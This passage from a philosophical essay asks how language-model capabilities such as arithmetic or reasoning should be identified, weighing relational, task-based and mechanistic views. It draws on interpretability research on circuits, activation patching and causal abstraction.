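A relational theorist might say that only some relations make arithmetic what it is. Being a component of long multiplication could be essential to it, while improving programming is not. This seems right, but only because multiplying long numbers involves adding up partial results. The theorist has chosen the relation by considering what the tasks require, and so relies on an intrinsic characterisation.

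To avoid this, a strict theorist could keep only the relations that hold in every model. In Cheng and colleagues' data, the largest effect outside mathematics that Qwen and Gemma share is an improvement on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, where Qwen's score rose from 11.8 to 53.6 and Gemma's from 52.3 to 78.6. It would be strange if improving conversation were part of what makes mathematics the capability it is. The training may just have taught both models to give answers that score better on the test. Moreover, Cheng and colleagues used a task, the same set of problems, to identify mathematics in both models.

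The core could also vary with the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Akeel Bilgrami's proposal that only the beliefs relevant to a conversation determine what a word means there. When someone offers sugar with coffee, it matters that both people think sugar is sweet, not what else they believe about it. Similarly, someone choosing a model for bookkeeping could ignore how its ability to do arithmetic relates to its ability to write poetry. But bookkeeping is a task, so the capability would no longer be identified purely by its relations to other capabilities.

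Alternatively, a model might have many arithmetical capabilities, one for each group of relations, so that two models could share some but not all of them. Eric Lormand similarly proposed that each word has several meanings. Margolis and Laurence reply that multiple meanings are unstable for much the same reason as single ones. The proposal is difficult to apply to capabilities because even a small group of relations involves other capabilities, whose own relations may have changed.

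Even when a core relation is obvious, such as the one between knowledge and recognising the limits of what one knows, we still have to identify knowledge in some other way.

### Similar roles

Perhaps P and Q share a capability because its roles in the two models are similar enough. Fodor and Lepore objected to this idea when applied to meaning. Everything is similar to everything else in some respect, so one has to say which respects count. The comparison may also be circular. If P's and Q's arithmetic are similar because both are connected to algebra, their algebra must be similar too, and that would depend on further capabilities.

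Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, defend similarity with an experiment. They built a simple model from Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a novel of about 522,000 words. The model represents each word by the words that occur near it. They then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. The words most similar to "glass" had included "chandeliers" and "prisms", but now included "saucer" and "waiter", because the story is set in a café. For "know", every similarity value changed slightly, but the nine most similar words stayed the same, in the same order.

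Adding 21 million words of philosophy to a larger model, built from 143 million words of Wikipedia, had much the same effect. The neighbours of "atomism" changed noticeably, while those of "can" hardly changed. So a holistic system can change everywhere but only slightly in most places, which is a good answer to the objection that holism makes all meanings wildly unstable.

However, Grindrod and colleagues can compare the lists only because "understand" is spelled the same in both models. Shared tasks let researchers match capabilities in a similar way. Researchers recognise algebra in two models by giving both the same algebra questions, which is an intrinsic way to identify it.

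A strict theorist could try to do without such labels by pairing the capabilities of two networks in whichever way preserves the most links. With the six-capability network, this fails once the link between 1 and 2 is removed. Pairing every capability with its old self leaves one link unmatched, but so does swapping 2 with 5 and 3 with 4. If 2 was arithmetic and 5 was translation, then by this method the model's old arithmetic is as good a match for its new translation as for its new arithmetic.

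The choice of measure matters too. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compares subjects by the proportions in which models use different kinds of reasoning step, with 0 meaning identical proportions. Mathematics and programming are 0.18 apart, programming and knowledge-based tasks are 0.69 apart, and different sets of knowledge-based tasks are 0.19 apart on average. A threshold loose enough to treat those sets as one subject would also merge mathematics with programming. The measure also isn't purely relational, because it describes what models do when they solve problems.

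Grindrod and colleagues suggest that successful communication may be a matter of degree, and the same could be true of sharing a capability. But a model's arithmetic might change so little in each of a hundred updates that it counts as the same capability each time, yet end up very different from how it started. The theorist would then have to give up either the threshold for counting similar capabilities as the same or the idea that sameness carries over from one update to the next.

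### One network for many models

The network could describe types of capability rather than the capabilities of a single model. Arithmetic would have a place in a general theory, and P and Q would both have arithmetic if each had something that fitted this place well enough. One can read Freiesleben's network this way. This reading makes the view much more stable, because retraining one model doesn't change the theory.

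Some holists similarly let the beliefs of a community determine meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they must say who belongs to the community and whose beliefs count when members disagree. They must also allow for the community changing its mind. A capability network based on Qwen would connect mathematics to better results on CodeContests, while one based on Gemma would connect it to worse results. An average over both might not describe either model accurately. The network would also need to be updated for new models, which can change the correlations between benchmarks.

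Models that don't fit are harder to deal with. If Q's capability lacks the usual connection to programming, the theorist has to explain why it is an unusual case of arithmetic and not something else. Lewis would answer that it comes closer to fitting arithmetic's place than anything else in Q does. But that depends on how much each relation counts towards the fit. The natural choice is to give most weight to the connection with correct sums, since Q's capability would hardly be arithmetic without it.

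Only the anchored view, not the strict one, allows that choice. The choice gives it a good answer to the objection from holism, because the connection with sums can stay the same while other relations change. But it also means that a capability as easy to test as arithmetic is identified almost entirely by its task.

### Reasoning in people and in models

The same question arises about a model that scores very highly on reasoning but very poorly on working memory. Freiesleben treats this combination as a mismatch with the human network. Reasoning and working memory tend to go together in people, so one might doubt that such a model has what we call reasoning in humans.

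On the strict view, a capability does not stay the same when its neighbours change, because its relations to them differ. But two people with different strengths would not share the capability either, so this problem is not specific to language models. Freiesleben holds that revising the network of relations to suit models would revise the meaning of "reasoning". If so, a psychologist who discovered something new about how memory affects reasoning would also be changing what the word means. It seems more natural to say that the psychologist had learned something about reasoning.

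The poor memory score also matters less than it seems to. People find long arguments difficult partly because they have to remember the earlier steps. With pencil and paper they rely less on memory, but they are still reasoning. A language model can usually refer back to the question and the steps it has already written, which may help it in a similar way. Researchers could test how much its reasoning depends on memory by preventing it from writing out steps and measuring how quickly its accuracy falls as the arguments get longer.

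Someone who defines reasoning by task would compare which problems the model and people get right, not just how many. Anwar and colleagues warn that capabilities can have a different "shape" in models than in people, even when the average scores match. Their example is GPT-4, a 2023 model, which counted less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number, such as 83, than a common one, such as 100. A person who could count to 100 would not normally have this problem. Newer models may not have it either, but such mistakes would be a better reason than a poor memory score to deny that a model reasons as people do.

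Anwar and colleagues also expect the mechanisms to differ. A mechanist who describes them in detail will therefore probably say that models and people have different capabilities. One who describes them more abstractly might find that both combine an argument's premises step by step.

A capability may be the same in two systems even if its roles in them aren't similar. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has never been to Omaha may share almost no beliefs about it with someone who grew up there, yet both can talk about the same city. Likewise, reasoning could relate to other capabilities quite differently in a model and in a person, and still be a capability to solve the same problems. If so, someone who hears that a model reasons well should expect it to solve new problems of that kind, but shouldn't infer anything about its memory.

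## Does each capability have its own circuit?

On the mechanistic view, two models share the capability to add if they add in the same way. This view would be easiest to apply if a model had one circuit for addition, used it for every sum, and used a different one for translation. Researchers have looked for such circuits in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and their findings depend heavily on how finely they divide a model into parts.

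### How researchers find a circuit

Most language models are stacks of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and an MLP block, whose thousands of neurons process each word's information separately. The heads and blocks all read from a shared running total and add their output to it, so each can affect any later one.

Researchers use a technique called activation patching to find the parts of a model that matter for a task. They run the model on two similar prompts. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". The researchers record the activity of every part on the second prompt, then run the first prompt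 again with the activity of one part, such as an attention head, replaced by its recorded activity. If this makes the model more likely to continue with "is", that part was carrying information about whether the subject is plural.

Patching each part separately takes one run per part, so researchers usually estimate the effects. A common method, EAP-IG, scores each part like this:

estimated effect = (activity on second prompt − activity on first prompt) × sensitivity

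Sensitivity is how much the model's score for the right answer changes per unit change in the part's activity. If a neuron's activity rises by 3 from the first prompt to the second, and each unit lowers the score by 0.1, the estimated effect is −0.3. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts, because the sensitivity at a single point can be misleading. The parts with the largest effects make up the circuit.

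### Four tests

Researchers usually evaluate a circuit by its necessity and sufficiency. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) argues that it should also be tested for consistency and specificity.

- Necessity: disabling the circuit makes the model worse at the task, by more than disabling a random set of parts of the same size.
- Sufficiency: the model can still do the task when only the circuit works normally and everything else has activity from the other prompt.
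- Consistency: mostly the same parts matter for every example of the task.
- Specificity: disabling the circuit harms its own task more than disabling another task's circuit does.

Hanna and colleagues measure sufficiency with the formula

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the full model's performance, m_0 is its performance when every part has activity from the other prompt, and m_C is its performance when only the circuit works normally. Suppose the model's preference for "are" over "is" is 0.9 normally, −0.5 with everything patched, and 0.69 with the circuit intact. Then F is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85, which means that the circuit recovers 85% of the performance.

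A mechanist needs all four tests. Some parts may be necessary for everything a model does, as a power supply is for every program a computer runs, so they can't distinguish addition from translation. If a circuit were specific but not consistent, the mechanist would have to explain why 23 + 34 and 47 + 63 exercise the same capability.

### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani measured necessity, consistency and specificity on six tasks. Two are adding two-digit numbers and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)". In a third, called indirect object identification, the model completes sentences like "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", where the answer is "Frodo". The other three are multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, an easy set of school science questions, and a hard set.

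They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit was every part that made this top 10% in at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and once with the neurons inside the MLP blocks. Each model has 234 to 1,188 components and about 229,000 to 350,000 of these neurons.

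Their measure of consistency, reuse, is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If 20 components matter for one sum and 18 of them are in the circuit for addition, reuse is 90%. Their measure of specificity, the specificity gap, is the accuracy a task loses when they disable its own circuit minus the average loss when they disable the circuits of the other five tasks. If those losses were 60 and 40 percentage points, the gap would be 20.

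The table gives the main results for EAP-IG and for a second method, RelP, which calculates sensitivity differently. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost when the circuit is disabled instead of a random set of parts, as a share of the model's original accuracy. The reuse figures are medians and the rest are averages.

| Parts | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
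| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across examples but hardly specific to one capability. Disabling the EAP-IG circuit for science questions damages addition about as much as disabling the circuit for addition does. RelP's gap averages 5.4 points across the five models but is close to zero in all except the two Gemma models. Neuron circuits are specific, but very few of the neurons that matter for one example also matter for most of the others.

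Some circuits were exceptions to these averages. Disabling the circuit for logical expressions reduced accuracy only slightly more than disabling random parts did, perhaps because some of the models were already not far above chance. Disabling the neuron circuit for indirect objects did not change accuracy on that task.

The researchers disabled parts by setting their activity to zero. Hanna and colleagues criticise this method because zero is an unusual value that can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons, but Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced the activity with its average. Their models are small by current standards, and none of the tasks requires several steps, so the pattern might not hold for larger models or harder tasks.

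Neuron circuits are also far from fully specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, disabling a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Disabling another task's circuit still removed 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks.

### When two methods disagree

Researchers often measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components the circuits share by the number of distinct components across both. Two circuits of 20 components each, with 10 in common, have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

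At the level of components, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, which counts against identifying a capability with its circuit.

The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, partly because the 0.56 is for EAP-IG alone, and RelP's circuits for different tasks overlap less. For neurons, the order is also reversed. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, while circuits for different tasks had almost none, except for the two sets of science questions. Neuron circuits therefore contain some information about the task that doesn't depend on the method, although 0.16 is still low.

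### Whether components are too coarse

Much of the overlap between component circuits is hard to avoid. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks. EAP-IG's circuit for a single example has 24 components, of which 20 to 24 are MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. Any two sets of 20 blocks from the same 26 must share at least 14. Disabling such a circuit also removes most of the model's MLP blocks, so it is unsurprising that performance drops on every task.

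An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. The overlap in blocks is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

Even so, some whole components seem to be specific to addition. Li and Subramani disabled the components that were in addition's circuit but not in the circuit of another task, and repeated this for each of the other five tasks. This removed 95% of the models' accuracy at addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. When they tested the other five tasks' circuits in the same way, disabling the components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

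Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from whole components, in somewhat larger models, and found little overlap between most tasks. They chose the smallest circuit that recovered 85% of performance, rather than a fixed percentage of components for each example. So Li and Subramani may have found high overlap partly because of how they built their circuits.

### Whether neurons are too fine

A model could add every pair of numbers in the same way despite the low reuse of neurons. In the small networks that learned modular addition, different groups of neurons responded to different answers, yet each network used one algorithm for every sum. If language models add in a similar way, a list of the neurons that matter for most sums would leave out much of the mechanism, and a mechanist would need to describe how the neurons are organised.

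A natural compromise is to use features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network learns to pick out from the model's internal state. Li and Subramani tried this on Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components, and features were about as specific as neurons. The improvement over neurons came mostly from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Disabling the feature circuit for addition also eliminated the model's accuracy at addition. This is the study's best evidence for a circuit that is fairly consistent and specific, though only for one task in one model.

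Features also help explain the odd result for indirect objects. When the researchers disabled the 256 features that mattered for most examples, the model still got every answer right. When they instead disabled the features that mattered most for each example, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the format of the prompt, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

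### Related tasks and shared circuits

Researchers have often taken overlapping circuits as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. According to Li and Subramani, Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that 78% of the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model, were also used in a task about coloured objects. The two tasks are fairly similar, however. To know whether the overlap reflects a shared algorithm, researchers also have to check how much either circuit overlaps with the circuits for unrelated tasks.

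Hanna and colleagues made that wider comparison in five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether language models have a division like the one some neuroscientists see in the human brain, where a language network handles grammar and word meaning but not mathematics or reasoning. Five of their ten tasks are formal, meaning they concern the form of language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects or forming the plural of an invented word like "trult". The other five are functional, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

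The main circuits consist of connections between components, a finer division than the components themselves. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for coloured objects contains 3.00%. The median overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.11, and it was only slightly higher between two formal tasks, at 0.15, so the models don't seem to have one set of connections for grammar in general.

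Closely related tasks did overlap more. Naming the capital of a country and naming the country of a capital overlapped by 0.43. The tasks about indirect objects, coloured objects and objects in boxes overlapped by 0.27 on average, which somewhat supports the older GPT-2 result. Arithmetic didn't overlap much with choosing a year later than a given one, although both involve comparing or combining numbers.

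Every MLP block appeared in every circuit. Leaving out the connections that all the circuits shared shrank the circuits by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. So these common connections don't explain why some pairs of tasks overlap more than others.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. They kept only the first task's circuit working, ran the model on the second task, and calculated F as before. The median F was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. Between the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits did them best, the formal tasks formed their own group. This division was clearer for circuits made of whole components or neurons.

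They consider this a valid way to compare mechanisms because, unlike overlap, it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. That is a good reason to prefer it, but 0.11 is a very low score when each circuit reaches at least 0.85 on its own task. Agreement and plurals may share something inside these models, but a mechanist couldn't conclude from this that they are a single capability.

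### One task in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared how three models do the same tasks. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary models with about a billion parameters each. OLMoE has 7 billion but uses only about a billion of them for each word. On the indirect-object task, all three gave the right name a higher score than the other name in more than 99% of cases.

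Xu selected attention heads by which words they draw information from, then replaced each head's output with its average. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy on indirect objects, in percentage points.

| Heads disabled | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that attend to the previous word | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Those that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Those that attend to the other name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

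A different kind of head mattered most in each model. Xu found similar variety on three other tasks. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had both the same main kind of head and a similar effect from it. Xu concludes that it is a mistake to ask for "the" circuit for a capability across models of this size.

Disabling random heads in the same layers usually did much less damage, so the main differences for indirect objects probably depend on which five heads were removed. However, Xu tested only one trained copy of each model and compared attention heads but not MLP blocks. The models might also follow a similar procedure at a more abstract level but use different heads for each step.

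An evaluator who measures only accuracy can also wrongly conclude that part of a circuit is irrelevant. Disabling the heads that attend to the other name barely affected OLMoE's accuracy, but it reduced the right name's lead over the other name in the model's scores from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu's results also give a reason not to identify a mechanism by what its heads attend to. In another task, the model reads where two people live and then completes a sentence about one of them. Xu disabled five heads in Pythia that attended to the right city, expecting accuracy to fall, but it rose from 49% to 86%. Most of these heads attend mainly to the start of the text, and Xu thinks their usual output had been interfering with the task.

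### Different circuits that work the same way

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, provide good evidence that circuits can differ without a difference in mechanism. They studied the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the right continuation is D. They used four sets of words, ranging from rare to common in the models' training data, and a fifth, mixed set. With three samples from each of these five sets, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

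The method goes through a model's connections one at a time and discards any that it can patch without changing the output much. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped almost as little, at 0.39, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

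To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words, then added those that appeared for only one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by an average of 73 on the others, so connections that seemed specialised for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

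They also replaced the model's internal state at the final word with the state from a sequence in another band. In all but the smallest model, the output then matched the other sequence's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps between bands worked almost exactly as well as swaps within a band.

Whole circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others, which probably explains the difference. The researchers also showed that their method can detect real differences by testing it on small networks they had trained to use two separate procedures.

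These results concern copying, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, so they may not extend to reasoning. Still, they give the mechanist a better criterion than overlap. Two circuits belong to the same mechanism if each can perform the other's task and their internal states are interchangeable. This fits the earlier reply that mechanisms should be described abstractly. But applying the criterion requires knowing what task the circuits perform, so the definition still depends on the task.

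The criterion is also hard to apply to Xu's three models. Pythia and OLMo learned their internal representations separately, so researchers can't simply copy part of one model's state into the other. We therefore still don't know whether they use one mechanism or several for indirect objects.

### Whether shared parts mean a shared capability

Two tasks can share components without exercising the same capability. All of Hanna and colleagues' circuits included every MLP block, but nobody would call forming plurals and naming capitals the same capability. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to all six of their tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and the other three were attention heads that seemed to have general roles. One of these heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

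Shared parts are better evidence if unrelated tasks don't use them, and better still if they carry the same information in both tasks. The shared parts in Llama's month arithmetic do carry the same information, since Feucht and colleagues could copy the sum from one kind of question into the other.

Li and Subramani also suggest that models may develop general routines, such as retrieving a word from earlier in a text, and reuse them for many tasks. A mechanist could accept this and say that retrieval is the capability and identifying indirect objects is one use of it. But then a model's real capabilities might not match the ones that benchmarks are named after. Evaluators would have to discover the real ones by examining the model's internals, and a list of one model's capabilities might not apply to another.

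Someone who defines capabilities by task can accept the differences between Xu's three models, because all three can identify the indirect object and how they do it is a separate question. This position is simpler than the mechanist's, but it leaves out differences in mechanism that developers need to know about. Disabling the same kind of head would ruin this capability in Pythia and slightly improve it in OLMo.

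### What overlap offers a relational theorist

A relational theorist could identify capabilities partly by which ones share machinery. Suppose we link two of Li and Subramani's six tasks whenever their circuits overlap substantially. With EAP-IG's component circuits, nearly every task would be linked to every other. If all of them were, we could rearrange the six in any of 720 ways without changing the pattern of links. With neuron circuits, the only clear link is between the two sets of science questions. Those two could trade places and the other four could be rearranged in 24 ways, which makes 48 arrangements with the same pattern. The links don't single out addition at either level.

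The theorist could use the exact amount of overlap instead of a simple link, which would probably remove most of these ties. But the measured overlap changes with the method and the size of the parts, even when the model stays the same. Addition in Llama could then become a different capability because a researcher switched from EAP-IG to RelP, which would be odd.

Running one task's circuit on another task gives a more promising relation, because the relation can be stronger in one direction than the other. Circuit size still affects the result, since larger circuits tend to do better on other tasks.

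## Can the internal mechanism itself be identified uniquely?

A mechanist can accept that different methods find different circuits, and still identify a capability with the algorithm that the circuits carry out. This works only if there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs. If several algorithms fit the same network, the mechanist has a problem similar to that of the relational view, where several assignments of capabilities could fit the same relations.

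### Matching an algorithm to a network

A network contains only numbers, none of them labelled "compare" or "carry the one", so researchers need a criterion for when a network runs an algorithm. A leading one is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some translation between their states, interventions on one have the same effects as interventions on the other. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds on this idea to explain what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

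Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. If only one pair matches, the answer is "no". An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results.

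Suppose a network represents the first two objects as numbers, x₁ and x₂. One neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ and another outputs x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by 0. The two outputs are equal exactly when the objects match, so a translation can map equal outputs to "match".

Researchers can test the translation by activation patching. They run the network on an input where both pairs match, but swap in these two neurons' activity from a run where the first pair didn't match. The algorithm now predicts "no", because one comparison has changed and the other hasn't. If the network also answers "no", and every other such swap turns out as predicted, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. In symbols, the requirement is

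τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω turns it into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's.

Trained networks rarely divide so neatly. Researchers who trained a network on this puzzle could not match the algorithm's steps to groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the coordinates that describe the neurons' activity. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a system implements an algorithm if the two match after some reversible re-description of the system's variables. Which algorithms a network implements then depends on which re-descriptions one allows.

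### Two circuits for one puzzle

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small logic circuits. Every variable is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no".

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| One step | B₁: does the first pair match? | D₁: does the first pair match? |
| Another step | B₂: does the second pair match? | D₂: are the pairs alike? (calculated directly from all four objects) |
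| Answer | "Yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal | Copies D₂ |

The circuits always give the same answer, but they seem to work differently. The second has no separate step for the second pair, and its answer doesn't depend on D₁.

Yet one can translate the second circuit into the first. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. The translation loses no information, since D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal.

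Interventions on the two circuits also match, if complicated ones are allowed. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". Setting B₁ to 0 in the first circuit changes the answer to "yes". Setting D₁ to 0 in the second circuit changes nothing. Getting the same effect also requires giving D₂ a new rule, under which it outputs "yes" if the second pair doesn't match. Every intervention on the first circuit has a counterpart of this sort in the second. If all reversible re-descriptions are acceptable, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm.

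### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the translation may be as complex as one likes, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer.
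3. At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that would lead to it.
4. The algorithm fits into the network, with a separate neuron for each step, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The theorem covers only interventions that set variables to values they could take on some input or after other such interventions. Researchers usually test networks this way too. Sutter and colleagues consider the theorem's conditions reasonable. For example, they prove that, ignoring rounding, language models of the usual design almost certainly meet the second condition before training.

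The proof constructs the translation layer by layer. The second condition ensures that an internal state contains enough information to recover the input, so the translation can calculate what the algorithm would do with that input. The third ensures that the translation can then select an internal state that makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. The translation therefore performs the algorithm's computation itself. This resembles Newman's objection, because if we can choose the translation freely, there is little left to check beyond whether the network has enough parts.

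### Algorithms in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could find such translations in practice. They trained a separate network to act as the translation and measured its success by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps on held-out examples after which the original network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This measures how well the swaps control the network's answers, not whether the network can do the task without intervention or normally uses the algorithm.

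For the puzzle about pairs, the most complex translation scored over 80% on a small, untrained network with random weights. Scores were even higher for Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, where the algorithm checks the order in which the two names appear. The match was perfect in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex translation was nearly perfect at every stage.

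The theorem doesn't cover these results, because an untrained network doesn't meet its fifth condition. They are strong evidence that a high score alone isn't enough to identify which algorithm a network uses.

But Sutter and colleagues don't show that researchers can match every algorithm to every network in practice. One algorithm for the puzzle, which begins by copying the first object, scored about 50% with every translation. They suspect that their translation network was too small. In another experiment, a translation that worked for the indirect-object task failed on names that weren't in its training data. They describe the translation in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

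### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Several explanations can also remain when the translations are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and a single output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Méloux and colleagues looked for such explanations in two ways.

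They first tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched their steps, accepting only matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms passed, and the search found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

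As the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first method, and fewer than 2% did with the second.

Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding more than four gates didn't clearly reduce it further. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons. However, the researchers also found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

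The totals exaggerate the mechanist's difficulty. Many of the 159 mappings place the same algorithm in different neurons, and someone who describes mechanisms abstractly would count these as one. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few cases to fit. But two different algorithms still passed the test with perfect scores in one network. If the algorithm defines the capability, this test can't determine which capability the network has.

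Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer may similarly be satisfied with any explanation that helps to predict and control a network. A mechanist about capabilities needs more than that, because a description of a network can be useful without being the one that determines what its capability is.

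### Allowing only simple translations

The natural response to the theorem is to restrict the translation. Researchers commonly allow only linear translations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones, or only rotations, which are a special case. The theorem doesn't apply to these. In the largest Pythia model, linear translations came close to a perfect match only after full training. Their success roughly followed the model's progress at the task, as it should in a good test of what a model has learned.

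There is also some reason to expect linear translations to find what a network uses, because later layers can easily read information stored linearly. But networks don't have to store everything linearly, and Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that clearly don't store symbols that way. A test limited to linear translations could miss such a mechanism, while a test that allows more complex translations could find mechanisms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy.

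Even linear translations can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical copy of a language model with one extra neuron. The neuron's value is −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The original model has a direction in its internal state that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

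Suppose the verb is singular when the state's value in this direction is negative and plural when it is positive. Suppose also that "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both have the value −0.5. Their states are then (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5), where the first number is the extra neuron's value.

A researcher now swaps only the sum of the two values, which corresponds to a direction halfway between them. The man's sum is −1.5 and the woman's is 0.5. Moving the man's state along this direction until its sum is 0.5 takes it to (0, 0.5). The second value is now positive, so the model continues with "are". This result wrongly suggests that the model makes verbs plural after female subjects, because the translation has connected a neuron that only records gender to a direction that controls verbs.

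Something similar seems to happen in Llama-3.1-8B. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64 on paper, but not when they add 18 and 11. If Llama had an internal variable for carrying, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers failed to find this variable using rotations, but *Parasite Features* found it using a slightly more flexible linear translation.

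Closer inspection suggested that the variable wasn't real. It combined a direction that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one and a perpendicular direction that moves the answer up or down by ten. When the researchers removed both directions from Llama's internal state, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the same carry information to move answers by amounts other than ten, which isn't part of addition. Language models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the removal test isn't conclusive, but it is good evidence that Llama doesn't normally add this way.

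Sutter and colleagues conclude that a match under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for finding a mechanism. Further tests exposed the false match in the Llama case, which gives mechanists some hope. They can require that an algorithm's steps contribute to the output when researchers don't intervene, as well as control it when they do.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some translation, however strange, but they argue that not every such match explains much. A good explanation should help predict what the system will do with new inputs and after further training.

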